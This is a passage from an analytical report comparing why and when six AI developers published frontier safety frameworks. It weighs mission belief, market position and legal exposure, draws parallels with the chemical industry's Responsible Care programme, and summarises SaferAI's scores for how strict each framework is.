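| Google DeepMind | Near the front | Near the front | A minority of Google's income, through its cloud business | Low, mainly smaller models |
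| Microsoft | Behind with its own models, but with access to OpenAI's | Behind with its own models | Most of its income | Low, mainly smaller models |
| xAI | Near the front | Somewhat behind | Small | Low, mainly older models |
| Meta | Somewhat behind | Somewhat behind | Very small | High when it published |

Meta's advertisers are businesses too, but they pay to reach its users and have little reason to ask about its bioweapons thresholds. Anthropic's customers are more likely to ask. More than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

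### What competitive position predicts

If companies adopt as much caution as their market position allows, OpenAI should have published first in 2023, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind close behind. If they are signalling to business customers, Anthropic and Microsoft should have been early, and Meta and xAI late. If they are trying to raise rivals' costs, the dates are harder to predict, but leading companies with closed models should publish frameworks and then seek laws that resemble them, while Meta should oppose any law that makes open release difficult.

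The mechanisms' predictions conflict most for followers. A follower may skip safeguards to catch up, or it may copy the leader's framework to look respectable. It can also do both by publishing a loosely worded document that changes little in practice. Competitive position could therefore explain almost anything a follower does unless we fix the prediction in advance, and the most sensible basis for that prediction is the follower's customers. We should expect a follower that sells to banks and hospitals to copy the leader, and one that depends on consumers or advertising to feel freer to skip safeguards.

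By this rule, xAI should have a late and loose framework. Having few business customers to reassure explains the looseness better than xAI's technical standing does, because Grok 4 was competitive with the best models when xAI finished the framework.

If competitive position explains companies' behavior, they should resist present-harm rules that threaten their main source of income. Limits on teenagers' use of chatbots would cost Anthropic and Microsoft less than OpenAI, Meta or xAI, while copyright claims could be expensive for all six companies. Regulatory exposure predicts much the same, so companies' responses to these rules do little to distinguish the two explanations.

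### When mission and market agree

The main difficulty is that the three companies with the strongest missions in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also had the best models. Either competitive position or belief in a mission would explain early frameworks from all three equally well.

The overlap is probably not a coincidence. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful had a reason to start working on it early, and the same expectation made some of them worry about it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he entered the field in 2014 because of the progress he saw and was working on AI's risks by 2016. If belief helped produce the technical lead, crediting the lead with everything that followed would understate the importance of belief.

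The order in which the leading developers published their frameworks is slight evidence about their motives. OpenAI had the stronger model and could more easily absorb a delay, but Anthropic published first. This counts against the idea that developers adopted frameworks because they could absorb a delay. It doesn't rule out signalling, because a little-known company has more need to prove itself than the maker of ChatGPT. However, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 fits belief better than signalling.

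Anthropic's later history also tests this explanation, because its market position improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 while the same founders remained in charge. If commitments depended mainly on what a company could afford, Anthropic's should have become stricter. Instead, in February 2026 it rewrote its framework to promise only what it thought it could achieve alone. The explanation could still be right if the required safeguards became expensive faster than Anthropic's lead grew, as the company's own account suggests.

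Microsoft is the most useful case for separating belief from signalling, because it has more business customers to reassure than almost any other company and shows little evidence of a safety mission. An early Microsoft framework would have strongly supported the signalling explanation, but the company published its framework in February 2025, seventeen months after Anthropic. Its Copilot assistants ran largely on OpenAI's models, however, so customers could look to OpenAI's framework. Microsoft had also published a general Responsible AI Standard in 2022, which may have given customers much of the reassurance they wanted.

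Meta's timing is less informative, because weak belief, few business customers for its AI and a reliance on open weights all predict a late framework. Its "uniquely enable" test is more informative, because an indifferent company could have been vague in many ways, but this wording lets Meta keep releasing weights as long as its rivals keep pace. If Meta dropped the test after moving to closed models, competitive position would be a likely reason, though its leaders' beliefs may also have changed with Alexandr Wang's arrival in 2025.

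## Regulatory exposure: the case that legal risk decides

Companies may also regulate themselves because they expect a law and want to delay it, soften it or write its first draft. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, five of the six developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. xAI, the sixth, never joined them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

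### How volunteering can prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a campaign for regulation to a new firm entering a market. An established firm can keep a newcomer out by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building enough spare capacity to flood the market. Citizens who want a law also face a barrier to entry, because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. An industry can deter them by behaving well enough that the law is no longer worth the effort. This leaves the citizens better off, unlike the threat of losses that keeps a new firm out.

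In simplified form, the argument rests on one condition. Let $B(v)$ be the public's benefit from the safeguards an industry adopts voluntarily, $B(r)$ the benefit from the safeguards a law would require, and $K$ the cost of campaigning for the law. The public campaigns only if

$$B(r) - B(v) > K$$

Suppose the law's safeguards would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost the public 30. Voluntary safeguards worth 70 are then enough to prevent the law, and the industry avoids providing the remaining 30, which may well be the most expensive part. If an accident has already angered people and a campaign would cost only 10, the industry has to offer 90, and it may prefer to risk the law being passed.

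Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If people respond to AI frameworks in the same way, a company that has published one has a reason to want its less careful rivals to publish something too. But people may be harder to reassure about an AI catastrophe than about pollution.

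### The chemical industry's experience

The best-studied case is Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry set up in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerge in industries that the public and government think are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

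Chemical companies also had legal and financial motives. *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study von Knebel wrote to draw lessons for AI, describes how they feared stricter and more expensive legislation if they did nothing. Some insurers also gave participants discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability cover.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how the programme worked. The industry's trade association required its members to take part in the programme, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The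 association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

To find out who joined and whether they improved, King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than this and clean if it emitted less.

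Large companies, well-known companies and companies that made little besides chemicals were more likely to be members. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. This makes sense if membership works as insurance, because a company with a poor record is more likely to need evidence of good intentions after an accident or in court.

Members improved more slowly than other companies in King and Lenox's basic analysis, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them, while members continued at their earlier pace.

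Companies with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, predicted each company's membership from conditions at its other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to comparable plants, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

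The association later introduced outside audits. Von Knebel adds that the security code it wrote after the September 2001 attacks helped lead to federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants. An industry's voluntary code can therefore become the model for a law that the industry had hoped to avoid.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers assess themselves much as the chemical companies did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises them for defining safety, judging whether they meet that definition, and interpreting the results. The Frontier Model Forum has little power to correct this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and that xAI is the only major frontier developer outside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models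 in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, partly because companies' claims mean little unless a trusted outsider verifies them.

The effect of a voluntary framework is harder to measure in AI than in chemicals. Researchers could show that Responsible Care had failed by using emissions data that the government had been collecting from every large plant. No such register exists for catastrophic AI risk, and a careless developer can have the same record of zero catastrophes as a careful one, so a framework could change nothing inside a company for years without anyone noticing.

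In other respects, self-regulation should be easier for AI companies. There are only a handful of them, and each wrote its own framework, so outsiders can compare the promises. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which was highly successful, according to one detailed study. The institute had few members, they faced little competition, and a government regulator could punish those that failed to cooperate. AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely, and the United States had no comparable regulator when they wrote their first frameworks.

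The tendency of the worst performers to join voluntary programs, seen in the chemical industry, is not obvious in AI either. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that eventually made the White House commitments, using what the companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. However, companies score higher by disclosing more, and large AI developers publish a great deal.

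### Two kinds of exposure

Laws on catastrophic risk affect the six companies in similar ways. Training a frontier model requires enormous computing resources, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can use those resources to identify the few companies doing it. Regulators can then place the burden on large developers rather than users. A rule meant to prevent AI-aided bioweapons will therefore usually cover all or nearly all of the six.

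Legal exposure differs somewhat among developers. A law that made developers responsible for modified copies of their models would be hardest on Meta, because it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Microsoft could leave some of the burden to OpenAI as long as it relied on OpenAI's models. Fines also vary with company size. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 2024 revenue, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion for Alphabet and $4.9 billion for Meta, but €15 million for Anthropic. These differences in fines are modest relative to what each company could afford to pay.

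Exposure to present-harm rules varies much more, because it depends on who uses a company's products. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they test consumer chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The seven included Alphabet, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic or Microsoft. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They are still useful evidence, because the FTC chose the recipients without reference to their safety frameworks.

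A company's legal history also affects its regulatory exposure. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an earlier settlement. In 2019, Meta agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The table combines this history with the size and age of each company's audience.

| Company | Consumer audience | Earlier enforcement | Present-harm exposure | Catastrophic-risk exposure |
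|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 3.5 billion people a day in 2025; open to teenagers | 2012 privacy order and $5 billion penalty; large European privacy fines | Very high | High, especially with open weights |
| Google | Several products with over 2 billion users; Gemini open to supervised children | 2011 privacy order; US rulings against its search and advertising monopolies | Very high | High |
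| OpenAI | About 800 million ChatGPT users a week in October 2025; open to teenagers | Temporary ban in Italy in 2023; no FTC order | High | High |
| xAI | Hundreds of millions of people on X; open to teenagers | Inherited Twitter's privacy order, which had led to a $150 million penalty in 2022 | Moderate at first, high since it took over X in 2025 | High |
| Microsoft | About 150 million monthly Copilot users in late 2025; games popular with children | Long antitrust history; $20 million children's privacy settlement in 2023 | Moderate | High, but lower for its own models |
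| Anthropic | Much smaller than ChatGPT's; adults only | No FTC order | Low, except on copyright | High |

Copyright is the exception because all six companies trained models on large amounts of other people's writing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, nearly four times its revenue for the previous year. A company with few consumers and no teenage users can therefore still have a great deal to lose from a present-harm claim.

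### What exposure predicts

If fear of catastrophic-risk laws explains the frameworks, the six companies should have published at about the same time, shortly before governments were due to act. That fear cannot explain which company published first, because they all faced much the same threat.

A framework's publication could also fall close to a regulatory event by chance. The White House commitments, the AI summits in Britain, Seoul and Paris, the start of the European Union's duties for general-purpose models, and California's framework law all came between July 2023 and September 2025. About two-fifths of the days in that period fall within a month of one of these events, so a framework that appeared near a summit is weak evidence that legal risk drove its adoption. The Seoul deadline is a better test, because the companies that signed there promised to publish frameworks by the Paris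 summit in February 2025. But a company that published just in time to keep that promise may have been more worried about its reputation than about a law.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, which made federal regulation less likely for a while. If companies adopt voluntary safety frameworks mainly to prevent laws, they should then have become less willing to do so, unless pressure from Europe or American states offset the weaker federal threat.

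The record of which chemical companies joined Responsible Care gives conflicting predictions about which AI developers should have adopted frameworks first. Large, famous companies were more likely to join, which would put Google, Microsoft and Meta ahead of Anthropic. But companies that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to join, because a scandal in the industry threatened their whole business. That pattern would put Anthropic and OpenAI first, since Google and Meta could rely on advertising revenue. Only OpenAI, with the most famous chatbot and hardly any other business, fits both patterns. Anthropic's earlier publication therefore doesn't clearly support this explanation.

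Legal risk can also affect how strict a framework is. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* explains that courts in negligence cases often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, a developer that doesn't may struggle to defend itself. This gives companies a reason to adopt the common practice, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to avoid promising more. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one largely avoids.

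Companies with the worst enforcement records should be most aware of the legal risk. We would expect Meta and Google to have written cautiously, and xAI to have done so by the time it finished its framework in 2025, while Anthropic had more room to be specific. But belief in the company's mission predicts nearly the same ranking. OpenAI is the most useful exception because it began with both strong beliefs and a large consumer business. A strict first framework from OpenAI would suggest that belief mattered more than legal exposure, and a carefully hedged one would suggest the opposite.

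The predictions about present-harm rules are clearer. On teenagers' use of chatbots and on copyright, the legal-risk explanation makes the same predictions as the competitive-position one, except that Google should also resist limits on chatbots. xAI and Meta should be most concerned about sexual deepfakes, because both offer image generators and run the social networks where people share the results. Microsoft has a particular stake in rules on hiring discrimination, because it owns LinkedIn.

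Copyright is an especially useful test of Anthropic's motives. A general concern about harm should make the company more accommodating towards authors than its rivals are. If legal exposure determines its behaviour, it should resist authors as firmly as any other developer does and cooperate only on rules that place little burden on it.

### Mistral and the limits of legal pressure

The simplest version of this explanation is that companies regulate themselves more when they face more law. Mistral is a good test because it is based in Paris and has less opportunity than an American company to treat Europe as a secondary market. It also promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered twelve companies' frameworks and none from Mistral, which still had no published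 framework according to assessments from 2026. Anthropic had published one in 2023, although the United States had no general AI law.

However, Maxwell and colleagues' theory is about preventing a law, and the European Union had already passed one in 2024. Once a law has passed, volunteering can no longer prevent it, and a company may reasonably do only what the law requires. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so it may have a framework that the public cannot see.

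The reply doesn't cover 2023, when European governments were still negotiating the law and Mistral could have adopted a framework voluntarily in the hope of softening it. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules instead, and the French government took a similar position. This is compatible with the theory, since a company with a powerful government on its side has less need to win over the public. But it means the text of a law is a poor measure of how threatened a company feels.

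European law also applies to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when they sell models in Europe, and all three have continued to publish frameworks. Perhaps they still hoped to influence unsettled American law, while Mistral had less at stake in the United States. A better version of the explanation would therefore be that companies volunteer when regulation is likely but its content is undecided. This version predicts that, as framework laws take effect, companies will drop voluntary promises that go beyond what the laws require. Without a prediction like that, the explanation could fit any outcome, because one could attribute a framework to fear of a coming law and the lack of a framework to a law already in force.

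Mistral would also be unlikely to adopt a framework if belief or competitive position were the deciding factor. Its chief executive is openly sceptical about AI catastrophe, its models have trailed the best American ones, and it has built much of its reputation on releasing model weights for free. Its lack of a published framework counts against the idea that legal pressure is enough to produce one, but doesn't help us choose between the other two explanations.

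## When each company published its framework

The six companies published the first versions of their frameworks over about seventeen months. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December, and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented Google DeepMind's version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Meta (2025) announced its framework more than eight months later, on 3 February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is dated only February 2025. The date for xAI is the least certain. METR links to a draft with 20 February 2025 in its file name, but xAI may have posted an earlier copy. xAI published the final version in August.

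The table pairs each date with the nearest of the six government events discussed earlier, from the White House commitments to California's framework law.

| Company | First framework | Nearest event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023 | 43 days before |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023 | 47 days after |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | 4 days before |
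| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 7 days before |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | Same month |
| xAI (draft) | 20 February 2025, going by the file name | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 10 days after |
| xAI (final) | August 2025 | Start of EU duties, 2 August 2025 | Same month |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks furthest from any of these events, but smaller events close to their publication dates are easy to find. Twelve days before OpenAI's framework came out, for example, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) described the company's work on catastrophic risk to a Senate forum. Asking whether a company had already promised to publish by a particular date is more useful than looking for nearby events.

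### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all six companies compared here, along with others such as Amazon, IBM, Samsung and Mistral. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, give examples, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company was not to develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to explain what role, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics would play in assessing the risks.

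The companies could choose their own thresholds, and the text contained no penalty for missing the deadline. In December 2025, six of the sixteen had still not published a framework that METR counted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names four that had published nothing suitable: Inflection, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

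Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Meta had published its framework a week early, so the objection must have been to its contents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

Of the six companies, only xAI was clearly late. An earlier copy of its draft may have been online by 10 February, but xAI had promised a framework, and the draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used". xAI took another six months to finish it.

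### Why the promise divides the six

Before the Seoul summit, none of the six had publicly committed to a date for its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by then even though they could have waited, which is some evidence of what they wanted. The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI released in February 2025 are better evidence that the companies wanted to keep a promise, or at least avoid breaking it in public. Microsoft traces the "genesis" of its framework to the Seoul commitments, and Meta says its framework is in line with them.

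The later frameworks still have some value as evidence, because other signatories ignored the same deadline and nobody punished them. But the order in which the three published means little. Meta may have been a few days ahead of Microsoft because its legal review was quicker. A deadline can also delay publication, since a company that finishes in September has little reason to publish before February. These dates don't show how long the three would have taken without the Seoul commitments, or whether they would have published at all.

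Google DeepMind is a borderline case. It published its framework four days before the pledge, and Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would discuss it at the summit. A critic in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* hoped that the company had been rushing to publish in time for the summit, because otherwise it had nothing stronger to offer. Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, about when Meta and Microsoft published theirs.

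Google DeepMind can still reasonably be grouped with Anthropic and OpenAI. Albergotti noted that the company had been working on early warning systems for dangerous capabilities for more than a year, and its researchers had already tried their tests on its best models. Google probably chose the week of publication with the Seoul summit in mind, but it had started the work long before. The summit may have moved the date by a few months, but that is less than the time between Google's publication and Meta's.

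The pledge required little new work from the three early publishers. The UK government said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". OpenAI welcomed the commitments as matching steps it had already taken, and described them as a pledge to publish frameworks like its own. The Seoul commitments therefore required more from the early publishers' rivals than from the early publishers. This is consistent with both the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for and a company's desire to raise its rivals' costs.

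### How the predicted orders compare

Six companies make fifteen pairs. If we treat the three frameworks from February 2025 as tied, the dates show which company published first in twelve.

Mission belief predicted that Anthropic would publish first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then the other companies. It does not predict which of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would publish first, but it orders the other eleven pairs correctly. This result depends on rating xAI by its conduct as a company. If xAI is rated by Musk's personal alarm instead, it should have been among the early publishers, and the explanation is badly wrong about one of the six companies.

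The version of competitive position based on technical leads fits the timing almost as well as mission belief does. It predicted that OpenAI would publish first, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind close behind, and it orders ten of its eleven pairs of companies correctly. The exception is Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic published three months earlier. Mission belief's whole advantage on timing therefore comes from this one pair. Three months is also a short time to draft a policy and get a board to approve it, and OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive during those months.

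Signalling to business customers does worse, because Microsoft published long after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which relied less on such customers.

If regulatory exposure explained the timing, the companies should have published close together, shortly before governments were due to act. Meta, Microsoft and xAI did, but they had promised to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs over eight months. In the chemical industry, size and specialisation both made companies more likely to join Responsible Care, but neither fits the order here well. Google, Microsoft and Meta were far larger than Anthropic and published later. xAI made little besides AI when it released its draft, and it was the slowest of the six to finish.

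Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their frameworks in the month after President Trump revoked the federal order on AI, when the threat of federal regulation had eased. This is only weak evidence against regulatory exposure as a reason for adopting frameworks, because a company that had promised a framework and nearly finished it would probably have published it anyway, and European rules were still coming.

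### Allowing for xAI's late start

Comparing publication dates alone is unfair to xAI, which did not exist until March 2023 and had no model to regulate until that November. It is fairer to count from when each company first released a model near the frontier. One workable standard for "near the frontier" is a score of about 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because that was the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Llama 2 scored 68.9%, which is close enough to count.

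Anthropic published its framework six months after releasing its first model, and xAI published a draft sixteen months after releasing its own. The order reverses if the count starts when each company trained its first model. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, about seventeen months before publishing its framework. That makes it slightly slower than xAI, which released Grok soon after training it.

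This comparison has a flaw of its own, because in 2022 there was no such thing as a safety framework. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic credits it with doing so. A company can reasonably answer only for the time in which it had both a model and the idea. The delay $D$ is then

$$D = t_{\text{framework}} - \max(t_{\text{model}},\ t_{\text{idea}})$$

where $t_{\text{framework}}$ is the date of the company's first framework, $t_{\text{model}}$ is the release date of its first near-frontier model, and $t_{\text{idea}}$ is 19 September 2023, when the first framework became public. For Meta, which released Llama 2 in July 2023, the clock starts in September. For xAI, it starts in November, with Grok. The table gives both measures, rounded to the nearest month.

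| Company | First near-frontier release | Months from that release | Months with both a model and the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 13 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | PaLM 2, May 2023 | 12 | 8 |
| xAI (draft) | Grok, November 2023 | 16 | 16 |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | 19 | 17 |
| Microsoft | Bing's chatbot, using OpenAI's GPT-4, February 2023 | 24 | 17 |
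| xAI (final) | Grok, November 2023 | 21 | 21 |

The same three companies are early and the same three are late on both measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind switch order on the first measure, but by less than a month. Anthropic's value is zero by definition because the count starts from its own publication.

The correction matters most for xAI. If its draft framework counts, xAI was about as quick as Meta and Microsoft, so its late entry into the market explains why it looked slower than they did. Late entry doesn't explain why xAI took twice as long as Google DeepMind, since Anthropic's framework was already public when xAI released its first model and OpenAI's followed the next month. If only the final version counts, xAI was slower than Meta on both measures.

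Microsoft's place in the table is also debatable, because Bing's chatbot ran on a model that OpenAI had trained. Microsoft's consumer AI group released its first large model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. If the table used that release, Microsoft would have published its framework six months before it needed to, making it the most cautious of the six companies. That is hard to believe of a company that had been selling access to GPT-4 for two years. But Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's models does show why it could feel less urgency than OpenAI.

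### Government pressure on the early publishers

The three early publishers may have had less freedom than the dates suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. OpenAI described its framework as "one more way" of meeting them, and Anthropic acknowledged that its existing safeguards overlapped significantly with the commitments. Anthropic went further than the commitments with its stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and its promise to pause if it could not meet those safeguards.

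The British government applied more specific pressure. According to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the technology secretary asked companies in September 2023 to set out their policies before the Bletchley summit. The government also recommended "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause. This is close to a description of a safety framework, and Google DeepMind later said its own framework followed this approach.

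In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British request, Anthropic praises the government for advocating such policies, says it would like every frontier developer to adopt one, and continues, "This motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could mean the government's advocacy or Anthropic's wish to set an example. The same document calls the policy unilateral. In remarks at Bletchley, published as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei instead attributed the policy to the difficulty of measuring AI's risks and the speed of its progress.

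Britain's request came in the same month as Anthropic's policy, which had already gone through the board and drawn on outside expertise from ARC Evals. Anthropic had also described the basic plan in its essay that March. The request may well have influenced when Anthropic published, but it probably didn't give the company the idea.

The summit's influence on OpenAI is easier to establish. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, written in the run-up to Bletchley, OpenAI announced a new team and promised a framework, then called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It published the framework less than two months later. Altman was dismissed and reinstated between the two publications, so that crisis cannot have prompted the work, though it may have given the company more reason to finish it.

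However, Meta and Microsoft faced the same pressure. Both had signed the White House commitments, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists both among the seven companies that answered the government's request. Meta (2023) pointed to the White House commitments in its reply. Microsoft (2023) described a safety board it ran with OpenAI to review frontier models before release, and supported internationally coordinated licensing of those models. Neither published a framework for another fifteen months. Government pressure helps explain why frameworks appeared in 2023 and not later, but it cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI published one that year while Meta and Microsoft didn't.

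Pressure is a better explanation for xAI. xAI had not signed the White House commitments and was not among the companies that answered the British request, which is unsurprising because it had not yet released a model. It first joined one of these initiatives in Seoul, and it published its draft around the deadline it had accepted there.

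## How much each framework commits its company to do

A company can publish a framework early and still promise very little, so strictness needs a separate measure. Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed one at SaferAI, a French nonprofit specialising in risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Of the other four companies compared here, Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%.

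### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned it into 65 weighted criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable signs would trigger a response. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

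A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 50% on one it covered moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider", so the total roughly measures strictness. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
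|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

All of these totals are low, partly because the standard is demanding. A company that copied the best clause on every criterion from the other frameworks would still reach only 54%. The differences between companies are more useful than the totals themselves, but one-point gaps mean little, because a different judgment on one or two criteria could reverse them. The clearest division separates Anthropic and OpenAI, both above 30%, from the other four, which are within five points of one another.

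Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. When the other three groups are averaged, OpenAI leads with 33%, followed by Anthropic at 29%, Google and Meta at 23%, and Microsoft and xAI at 16%.

Each score also applies to a particular version of a company's framework. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings in July 2025, and the researchers rescored companies that later revised their frameworks. The scores are for OpenAI's version from April 2025, Anthropic's version 2.2 from May, xAI's final version from August, and Google's version 3.0 from September. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. The scores therefore reflect what these companies were promising in 2025, and are only indirect evidence of how strict their first frameworks were.

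### Who decides

Executives usually have the final say over whether a model is safe enough, so the frameworks differ mainly in who else can see the decision, challenge it or overturn it.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. About once a year, an outsider would check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

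OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can decide without it, but a committee of the board can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% each for the advisory group and the board committee, and 0% for internal audit, which OpenAI's framework does not mention.

Microsoft assigns risk decisions to senior executives, subjects its framework to independent internal audit and protects employees who report concerns. A large listed company would probably have such arrangements anyway, which may be why Microsoft outscores Meta, Google and xAI on governance despite its low total.

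Google is also part of a large listed company, yet it has the lowest governance score of the six. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that would oversee the process, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Since Google had already named the councils, the vaguer wording looks deliberate. Meta mentions a leadership team but no internal audit or board committee, and xAI promises to protect whistleblowers but doesn't explain how test results would reach its senior managers.

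### What triggers a response

A threshold is easier to enforce if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is unusually specific. It requires a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of acceleration that would count, but version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates".

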